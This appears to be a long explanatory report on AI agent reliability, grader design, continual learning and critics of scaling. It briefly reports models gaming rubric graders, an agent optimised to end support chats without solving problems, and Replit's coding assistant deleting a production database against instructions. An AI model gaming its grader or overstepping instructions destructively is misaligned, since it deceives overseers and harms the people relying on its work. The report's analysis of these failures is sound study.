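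*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case documented by Mahmoud and colleagues. After training, a grader with a rubric preferred the new model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the questions, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to whether an answer mentioned particular points, so the model learned to include more, and its answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate. Some rubrics also gave credit for telling the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can do in every answer without assessing anyone's safety.

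One partial remedy, tested in *Rubric Dropout*, is to ignore a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each step of training, so the model can't rely on satisfying a fixed list. Ignoring 30% to 50% of them worked best. According to a stronger grader, this improved answers by up to 3% on one outside test and 7% on another. The method narrowed the gap between the two graders but didn't close it, and the stronger grader may have biases of its own.

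### Learning from real use

Erdil and colleagues expect that with enough practice in simulations, models will be able to learn from successes and failures in real jobs, without custom-built graders. Some companies already use real work in a more limited way. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' data into training tasks. Foody wants businesses to start from a freely available model and train it for their own needs.

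Real work would provide the delayed consequences and untidy files that simulations leave out. But it wouldn't allow the repeated attempts that make reinforcement learning effective. A company can't pay the same invoice 64 times to find out which way works best, and each mistake costs it money. It could have the agent practise on copies of old invoices, but then it would need a grader again.

Customer feedback is also easy to misread. If a company counts every closed support chat as a success, training will make the agent better at getting customers to end chats, whether or not their problems are solved.

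## Do agents become more reliable as they become more capable?

AI agents complete a given task more often as they improve, but they have not become much more consistent. An agent that finishes 90% of its tasks may fail today at something it did correctly yesterday, and its user can't easily tell which results to check. This is a nuisance when the agent assists a person, but it could rule the agent out for doing a job alone.

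### How small errors add up

Like a report with 20 requirements, a job with many steps can easily fail on one of them. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the result, it will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it would finish 90% of such jobs. To finish 99% of them, it could make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

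This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them. Human workers do repair errors, as when a clerk who types £540 instead of £450 notices that the totals don't match and corrects the entry. If the agent noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its errors in time, only 0.1% of its steps would do lasting damage, and it would finish 90% of the 100-step jobs. Better checking can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate.

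Agents have become better at adapting after mistakes. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared failed attempts by an early GPT-4 model and a newer one. The newer model was much better at changing its approach instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information, as is often the case in office work. For example, an invoice with the wrong account code goes through like any other, whereas a software bug may crash the program.

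### Toby Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's measurements. Instead of counting steps, Ord assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. The agent's chance of success then falls with the length of the task in the same way that a radioactive material decays:

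S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

*S(t)* is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task the agent can do at a chosen success rate, *S*:

t = h × log₂(1/S)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, its limit for an 80% success rate is 3.2 hours, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. For 90%, the limit is about an hour and a half. For 99%, the logarithm is 0.0145 and the limit is about nine minutes. A 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly what METR now finds for the best models, would mean a 99% horizon of only 35 minutes.

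The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The model is more encouraging about progress over time, because it implies that reliability follows capability after a delay. If horizons keep growing, the 99% horizon will eventually reach any length that the 50% horizon has reached. Ord put the delay at about four years when horizons were doubling every seven months. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures suggest, the delay is about 22 months, and each further "nine" of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another year. METR's original data support the idea that horizons at different success rates grow together, since the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days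 and the 50% horizon every 207.

### Whether the failure rate is really constant

Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, using one estimated number per agent instead of two. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives some support for this from other tasks. Across 10,664 attempts at tasks of varying length, a constant failure rate best described 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly.

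METR's measurements of people show a different pattern. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed at 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. People may be better than agents at recovering from earlier mistakes, but the figures also combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

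In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which can be written as S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᶜ). This is the half-life model when *c* is 1, but when *c* is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has kept going. The estimate of *c* was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

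*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests another interpretation, in which a long task is harder than a short one, as a stronger opponent is harder to beat at chess. In its simplest form, this is METR's curve with *k* set to 1, or h/(h + t). For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the three formulas give the same success rate on a 10-hour task but different rates at most other task lengths.

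| Assumption | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Failure rate that falls during the task (*c* = 0.6) | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |
| Task length as a difficulty rating | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes | 20% |

METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the half-life model predicts about three times. That favours the other two formulas. The data don't show which of them is right at 99%, a success rate Ord considers necessary for much useful work, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". An employer can't easily measure them either, because even 300 consecutive trials without a failure would only just rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

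A falling curve also doesn't prove that agents get safer as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, but half its tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. If the tasks all take 10 hours, it will fail 53% of them. Lengthening them to 20 hours will remove only 7% of the remaining successes, because nearly all of those were on easy tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can't rule it out.

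If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, repeated attempts at the same task will tend to have the same result. Zhao used the amount of agreement between attempts to separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in the failure rate during a task. With these separated, METR's data showed no sign that agents' failure rates fall as they work. In an older version of the data, the five strongest models' failure rates seemed to rise as they worked, but the newer version gave weaker support for this. The analysis assumes that the beginning of a long task is as easy as the same work would be on its own.

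Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next. When the task was 24 steps long, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got every step right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the task was 48 steps long, it got the first 24 right in only 573. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, which added 144 tokens. A second model showed the same decline when its task grew from 48 to 96 steps.

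These were small models doing sums, so the result may not apply to a leading agent doing accounts. If it does, compounding a fixed error rate understates the difficulty of a long job, because the error rate rises in later steps. Zhao also found that when the model received steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, with the correct starting value, its error rate went back to that of a short task. An employer could divide an agent's work in the same way, but a person or program would have to make sure that each starting value is correct.

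### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures to describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%

pass^5 = 0.9⁵ = 59%

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily pick out a good attempt. An engineer who asks for five faster versions of a program can time them all and keep the fastest. A customer who asks an airline's agent for a refund gets the result of a single attempt, so pass^k is a better guide for the airline.

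Pass@5 and pass^5 differ only if an agent's results vary on the same task. A second agent might also succeed 90% of the time, but always succeed on nine kinds of invoice and always fail on the tenth. Both measures would then be 90%. Most employers would prefer the second agent, even though the two have the same average success rate, because they could give the tenth kind of invoice to a clerk and rely on the agent for the rest.

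### What Princeton's researchers found

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured such differences directly by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of them.

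Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. They divided reliability into four parts, as industries such as aviation and nuclear power do.

| Part of reliability | What it measures | How the newer models did |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same result, method and cost | Still low, and often lower in larger models |
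| Robustness | Whether performance survives rewording, faulty tools and changed formats | Good with faults and formats, but many models were still sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better calibrated, but not always better at picking out failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how bad the consequences are | Fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

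For the consistency of results, the study uses this formula:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed. A task the agent completes in all five attempts scores 1, one it completes in four scores 0.36, and one it completes in three scores 0.04. A task it always fails also scores 1, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

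Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied a lot, which made their costs hard to predict. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their accuracy had improved faster than their reliability.

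Rabanser and colleagues think larger models may be less consistent because they have more ways to approach a task. Their formula for consistency could be another reason, because it gives a small model a perfect score of 1 on any hard problem it fails every time. A model that has progressed to solving the same problem three times in five scores 0.04. Some of the inconsistency in larger models may therefore be a stage on the way to solving problems that smaller models can't solve at all, though the employer still has an unpredictable agent in the meantime.

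The finding about predictability may matter more for replacing workers. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. An agent that states 80% confidence for every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor find the failures. Picking out likely failures is a separate skill, which the researchers call discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not noticeably improve, and in some of the latest models it got worse.

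The study found that two years of ordinary progress, in which models became larger and their training changed, produced little improvement in consistency. This finding is weaker than the conclusion on the study's accompanying website, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, that "scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem". Rabanser and colleagues interpret the gains in calibration and safety as a sign that developers trained for them. If training for consistency also works, the broad reading of the scaling claim could still be true, although the strict reading would be less plausible.

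The study has other limits. It covers only two tests, with one scaffold for each, and a language model judged whether agents had broken the safety rules. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective. With only five attempts, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 for consistency, not zero, because some of its results would happen to agree. The study includes neither GPT-6 Astra nor any of the Claude Fable models, so agents may have become more consistent since.

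### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable. The arithmetic partly supports it. An agent with an average success rate of 90% must score at least 0.64 for consistency, and one with an average of 99% must score at least 0.96, because a higher success rate leaves less room for results to vary. The half-life model also implies that agents become more likely to complete any given task as they improve. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes a one-hour task 71% of the time, and one with a 40-hour horizon completes it 98% of the time.

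Employers give better agents longer and harder work, so they may end up with a similar share of failures in more important projects. A high success rate also doesn't limit the damage from the remaining failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and no number of successful edits would make up for that if the company had no backup. The Princeton researchers leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

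The objection also assumes that an agent able to do hard tasks will reliably do easy ones. A Google DeepMind test of 544 questions that most people can answer gives reason to doubt this (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The questions come in families of four similar versions, and on the strictest measure a model gets credit for a family only if it is right every time.

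The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on the first attempt, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). All five got at least one answer right in every family, so their problem was dependability, not a complete lack of ability. Weaker models were much less dependable, and one had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could do at least once and what it did every time.

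For the best models, much of the fall comes from compounding. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will give four right answers in a row 92% of the time, as would a person with the same error rate. The questions the models get wrong are surprising, since some of the same companies' models have contributed to major mathematical proofs.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Poor visual perception could be a lasting problem for agents that work by looking at a screen. But Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so models will do better on easy questions in general than they did on this test. They also tested models answering one question at a time, without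 the tools and checks that a scaffold could provide.

### ShellBench

ShellBench tests whole agents on errands such as checking a bill or arranging an appointment. The OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit that develops open-source agent software, launched it in November with several partners. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) describes 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, some of them out of date or contradictory. Some workspaces also contain phishing emails. Ninety of the tasks have rubrics, with a total of 721 criteria, including 381 about safety. An agent must meet every criterion for a task to pass it.

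ShellBench's launch results covered 53,100 attempts by 12 models, each in up to five harnesses. Koc (2026) reported in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of the time. Faisal (2026) reported in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* that agents failed at least one safety check in 15.7% of attempts. A larger version of the study in December, with 84,600 attempts by 19 models, again ranked GPT-6 Astra first and found safety failures in 17.1% of attempts.

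GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times. If it had the same 62.5% chance of passing every task, those figures would be 95% and 24%, so its success depends heavily on the task. It passed about half the tasks all three times, failed a quarter all three times, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter. An employer could work around the tasks it always fails. The tasks with mixed results are a bigger problem, because one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

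On ShellBench, agents across all the models passed 42.9% of individual attempts, and passed all three attempts at a task 26.5% of the time. Better models were also more dependable by this measure, as GPT-6 Astra repeated its successes much more often than the average agent did. This doesn't conflict with Princeton's result, because ShellBench counts only repeated success, while Princeton's formula also gives a higher score for repeated failure.

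The newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 58.8%, less than its predecessor. But its pass rate rose from 50.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 66.4% at the highest, the best result of any model at that setting. All but one of the 19 models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest. This is good evidence that using more computing power while a model works can make agents more dependable, as one would expect under both readings of the scaling claim, though GPT-6.2 Astra still failed about a third of the time at its highest setting.

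ShellBench has stricter requirements for a pass than many users would. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support its choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220 times. In 518 attempts, they failed only because they didn't name all the required files. Most of these answers would have satisfied someone who only needed a restaurant, but the missing files might matter to a company that had to justify a payment to an auditor.

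Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reported that omissions accounted for 51% of the failures, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the missing information. Such omissions look easier to fix than a lack of ability, since a critic like the one used on the Remote Labor Index could detect what is missing.

The safety failures also include omissions. In another task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion that required the agent's plan to allow for picking up a child from school. No child was actually left waiting, and the score doesn't account for how serious a failure would be. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% still failed a safety criterion. A supervisor who checked only whether the answer was right would have missed these failures.

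The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol did most of the grading, and it also took part in the test and came third. People who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with 89.9% of them, but they confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had identified, so the true rate of safety failures may be lower than 17.1%. Koc and colleagues didn't compare verdicts on whole tasks, where a single grading error can turn a pass into a failure, so grading errors could explain some of the apparent inconsistency. The requests also came from people's personal lives, and an agent might do better or worse at an office job with written procedures.

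### Why an assistant can make mistakes that a worker can't

A 62.5% success rate can be good enough for an assistant. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. When a customer service agent works alone, its mistakes reach the customer. The researchers argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

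How reliable an unsupervised agent has to be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose an agent processes invoices, a clerk can check each one for £2, and every mistake that gets through costs the company £400. Checking is worthwhile as long as:

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

At a 1% error rate, unchecked mistakes cost an average of £4 per invoice, so the company should keep the clerk checking until the rate falls below 0.5%. If a mistake cost £20,000, the limit would be 0.01%, or one invoice in 10,000. If a mistake cost £10, even an agent that was wrong 15% of the time could work unchecked. Agents are therefore likely to work alone first where mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse, even if they are better at other tasks.

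The calculation assumes that the clerk has to check every invoice or none. If the agent could flag a tenth of the invoices as doubtful, and those included nine out of ten of its mistakes, checking them would cost 20p per invoice, averaged over all the invoices. The remaining mistakes would cost another 40p. The company would spend 60p per invoice instead of £2, even though the agent made as many mistakes as before.

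Such an agent could replace most of the clerk's checking at a 1% error rate, long before it was accurate enough to work unchecked. It would need to be good at discrimination, and the newer models had made no clear progress at that on GAIA, the more open-ended of Princeton's two tests.

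## Do current systems lack something that scale cannot supply?

Current AI systems lack some abilities that human workers have. The most important one for replacing those workers is learning on the job. Critics also point to learning from few examples, understanding the physical world, forming goals from experience and reasoning with symbols. Each criticism has some merit, but several predictions that language models would never do certain things have already proved wrong, some within months.

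### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) described spending more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce a podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays. Patel rated the models about five out of ten. A new human editor might start no higher but would get better, whereas Patel could only keep rewriting the model's instructions.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student plays until the first mistake, then leaves, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play. No beginner will play well at the first attempt, however good the instructions become, because some of what a player knows can't be written down.

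Models do learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model made better suggestions for the next one, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Summaries preserved only part of what the model had learned, and Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation it had worked out with Patel because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped at that point.

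*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve with experience, defines the problem in a way that covers both sides of the argument:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, *s* is whatever the scaffold stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and *e* is new experience. *U* is the method that turns the old weights and notes into new ones. In products such as Claude Cowork and Codex, experience on the job changes *s* but not θ. Patel thinks changing *s* will never be enough.

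Researchers have known since 1989 that updating a neural network's weights, θ, to teach it a new task can overwrite what it learned before. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, reports a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where AI is furthest behind people, but thinks the field has spent its time on the wrong problems. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for updating the weights may be closer than most people assume.

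Even a method that worked might be expensive for small employers. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel points out that a chip is efficient only when it uses the same weights for thousands of requests at once, and estimates that the most efficient number for one Chinese model is more than 2,400. A large company with its own version of the weights could send that many. One person with a private version might pay 100 times as much for the computing. A supplier could avoid most of this extra cost if it could store what an agent had learned in a small add-on to shared weights.

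Learning on the job would also make agents harder to replace. Today a programmer can start a project with Codex and finish it with Claude Code. But if an accounts agent had spent a year learning about a company's suppliers, the company would lose that knowledge by switching to a rival agent. The agent's vendor could then charge much closer to a clerk's salary than it could if agents were interchangeable.

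### Long inputs, notes and retraining as substitutes

The newsletter Interconnects replied to Patel in 2025 that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". An agent may not need its weights to change if it can find everything relevant to the job and has enough computing power to think about it.

Dario Amodei made a similar case to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company. A new engineer might need six months to understand the company's code, but Claude can read the code and start work. Patel replied that code is already a written record of the work. A clerk who learns something by telephone has no such record to pass on unless somebody makes one.

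Amodei described two obstacles to longer inputs. Chips have to store intermediate results for every token, and a model may do badly on long inputs if its developer trained it on short ones. There has been progress on both. In OpenAI's test of finding particular passages in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finding a passage is easier than learning from it, though. Epoch AI has models play the same game ten times and counts only their best score from the last two. When the record of play gets too long, the software compresses it, so a model must write notes to keep specific details. Most models gained little when Epoch AI let the record grow beyond 250,000 tokens, but the Claude Fable models improved significantly. Newer models also seem to make better use of notes. According to monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5*, a blogger's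 reading of Anthropic's launch announcement, the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8.

Another substitute is to retrain the model often. A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied to Patel that developers could train the model further on recent work every week, and eventually every day. This would be clumsy, but researchers would have better solutions by the end of 2028 because AI would be doing much of the research by then. Patel estimated a 50% chance that AI would learn as well as a human employee by 2032.

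The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the idea that people learn in an entirely different way from models. A person at work notices that something went well or badly and adjusts, much as a model does in reinforcement learning. Greenblatt thought that models can't judge their own work dependably and that they learn less from each experience than people do. Both are matters of degree, and both were improving. Greenblatt also thought that a little extra training would probably fix models' problems with Patel's podcast tasks, and that poor learning wasn't yet what limited agents in most useful work.

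AI labs pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asked why they would bother if a system that learns like a person were close. Amodei answers that the environments are meant to help models generalise, not to cover every skill. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text, and its successor generalised because its training text came from all over the web. Amodei expects the same from a wide enough range of practice tasks. Experiments on transfer between environments have so far found real but mostly modest gains, so Patel's question is still fair.

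### What experiments on agents' memory have found

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that an agent learned anything, because it might have done just as well on each task without the others. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each agent twice, once with its experience of earlier problems and once starting afresh every time. They then calculated:

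gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 20 of the 80 points available.

In one of the six tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database's owner reorganises it, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

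Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain across the six tasks, 25.4%, with the whole history left in its input. When the same model kept notes instead, its gain fell to 18.2%. ACE, a memory system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, did worse still. With GPT-5.4, it produced a gain of 8.6% at $62.80 per run, while the plain history produced 20.1% at $18.40. Another memory system, Mem0, about matched the plain history, so specialised memory wasn't always harmful. Agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs after feedback had contradicted them.

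The best agent learned clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but hardly at all in poker, epidemiology or programming. The programming result fits Amodei's claim that a model can get what it needs by reading the code, but an agent that failed to learn would produce the same result. Asawa and colleagues tested models from early 2026 on sequences of tens of problems, and none of the systems updated its weights.

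*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, is closer to a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, each set in one role. In one series, the role is an engineer who maintains an old chip design. The agent first identifies which later bug fixes affect the company's chips, then measures a fault, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments use the results of earlier ones. To reach the next assignment, the agent has to meet every requirement of the current one, and there are 27 on average.

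Claude Opus 5 did best, but it finished only 28 of the 120 series (23%), even though it passed 86% of the first assignments and could revise each failed assignment once after feedback. Most of that drop could come from ordinary compounding rather than a failure to learn. An agent that passed 75% of assignments, with no learning or forgetting, would finish about 24% of the series (0.75⁵). To measure learning, the researchers would have to run the test again and wipe the agent's memory before each series, which they suggest but haven't done.

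The exam gives clearer evidence about scaffolds. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments in the Hermes-Agent scaffold and 17% in OpenClaw. Better engineering can evidently improve results a lot without changing a model's weights. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an earlier test in a simulated workplace, found that agents were poor at drawing general lessons from their experience, which is harder to fix by improving how they store notes.

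GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, show how much worse a model can do when it keeps only its own notes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the scaffold preserved its hidden reasoning. At a low reasoning setting the difference was much larger, 17.5% against 98.0%.

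Patel is therefore right that written notes are a poor substitute for what a model has worked out. But OpenAI closed the gap without changing any weights. It is still unclear whether preserving a model's reasoning will work over six months in a job, which is much longer than any of these games.

Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning would have a satisfying solution in 2026 looks too optimistic, with less than four weeks of the year left. Agents' memories are much more useful than they were in January, but in August Patel was still writing about continual learning as something yet to come.

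### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise badly. In a 2025 interview announcing a return to an "age of research", he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first. He doubted that scaling them up 100 times would transform them, and guessed that a system able to learn like a person was five to 20 years away.

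Amodei accepts that it is a puzzle why models train on trillions of words, far more than any person hears. His explanation is that a newborn's brain already has structure from evolution, whereas a model's weights start out random. Pretraining may therefore supply some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in childhood. An employer's concern is how much experience the finished model needs to learn something new, and Amodei thinks models are good at this when the experience is in their input.

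ARC-AGI-3 is the best test so far of whether current systems lack something that scale cannot supply. ARC Prize, which designs tests of how efficiently AI acquires new skills, had about 500 members of the public play the test's games and counted their moves. It expected AI to need more moves than people even after it learned to win. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

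That refutes the prediction that models would always need more trial and error than people in an unfamiliar setting. It doesn't refute Sutskever, who was also talking about how much training it takes to produce such a model. The learning was also expensive. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough for ARC Prize to pay people for about 1,470 attempts at a game, before bonuses. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, and learning those quickly doesn't guarantee learning an employer's taste. Claude Fable 5.1 still produced an overcrowded chart after Epoch AI gave it many examples of Epoch's house style.

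### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who left Meta to found his own company, argues that text contains too little of what people know. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two million bytes a second through the eyes. The total, about 10¹⁴ bytes, is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The child has learned from this visual data that unsupported objects fall and a hidden toy still exists.

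LeCun wants AI to learn a "world model" that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. His approach predicts an abstract description of the next scene and leaves out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes recent work by Ying Wang with LeCun and two others, in which a world model adapts while it plans, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. This work therefore addresses Patel's complaint as well as LeCun's, though for robots.

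In a 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example of a phone that moves when someone pushes the table it is lying on. He said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models soon answered such questions correctly, so text evidently contains more about the physical world than he thought, at least indirectly.

Still, agents' weaknesses fit LeCun's argument well. On the Remote Labor Index, they drew houses whose design changed from one view to the next. On Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, visual mistakes caused most of the wrong answers. His criticism is therefore serious for agents meant to replace architects, video editors and anyone who works with their hands. It matters much less for an agent replacing an accounts clerk, who works mostly with documents and numbers, although that agent still has to read the screen.

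### Goals learned from experience

Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that a language model learns what people would say, not what will happen. He said predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change the outside world. An animal tries something, sees the result and adjusts, but a model in ordinary use gets no feedback on whether its answer was good. Sutton thought understanding how a squirrel learns would take researchers most of the way to human intelligence.

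Models no longer learn only by imitation. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent tries to make a program pass its tests, and the result changes the agent's weights. Most people would call passing the tests a goal. But a developer chose the task and built the grader, and the learning stops when the model is released. Patel put a version of Sutton's complaint to Amodei, saying that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need a specially built environment to learn PowerPoint.

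*Continual Learning Exam* ranks agents by how much of their learning they direct themselves. At the lowest level, fixed rules determine what an agent remembers. At the second, the agent decides what to learn from its work and checks whether the lesson was right. At the highest, it chooses its own research problems. Current products are at the lowest level and show signs of the second.

Most jobs don't need the highest level. An employer wants the accounts agent to pursue the company's goals and would be alarmed if it developed its own. But the agent does need one ability from Sutton's list, which is finding out what happened after it acted. If a supplier stops offering a discount because of a rude email, someone has to connect the two events, and a language model that closed the task weeks ago is unlikely to.

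### Symbolic reasoning

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks pick up patterns without reliably learning rules. A network may fail on sums unlike those in its training, for example, while someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length. In a 2022 essay, Marcus said deep learning was "hitting a wall". He wants hybrid systems that join neural networks to symbolic programs, which apply a rule the same way every time.

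Marcus's supporters can cite the tests in which leading models sometimes get easy questions wrong. They can also point out that the best agents already write and run ordinary programs, which Marcus said in 2025 had vindicated the hybrid approach. ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code in one version of the games. For a maze with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

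But the 99.9% score came from a scaffold without those tools. In the scaffold that carried forward only the model's notes, the model invented shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to keep track of the pieces and plan moves. Symbols were useful, as Marcus predicted, but nobody had to build a symbolic reasoner into the network. That favours the broad reading of the scaling claim. It also narrows the disagreement, because it doesn't matter to an accounts department whether the network or a spreadsheet formula adds up the invoices, as long as the agent uses the formula when it should.

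### Barriers that fell

Scores on tests designed to expose AI's limits have often stayed low for years and then jumped. On the first version of ARC, models' scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing power, according to a statement by ARC's co-founder François Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. Chollet said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. Scores on the third version rose faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models in the spring of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test later that year.

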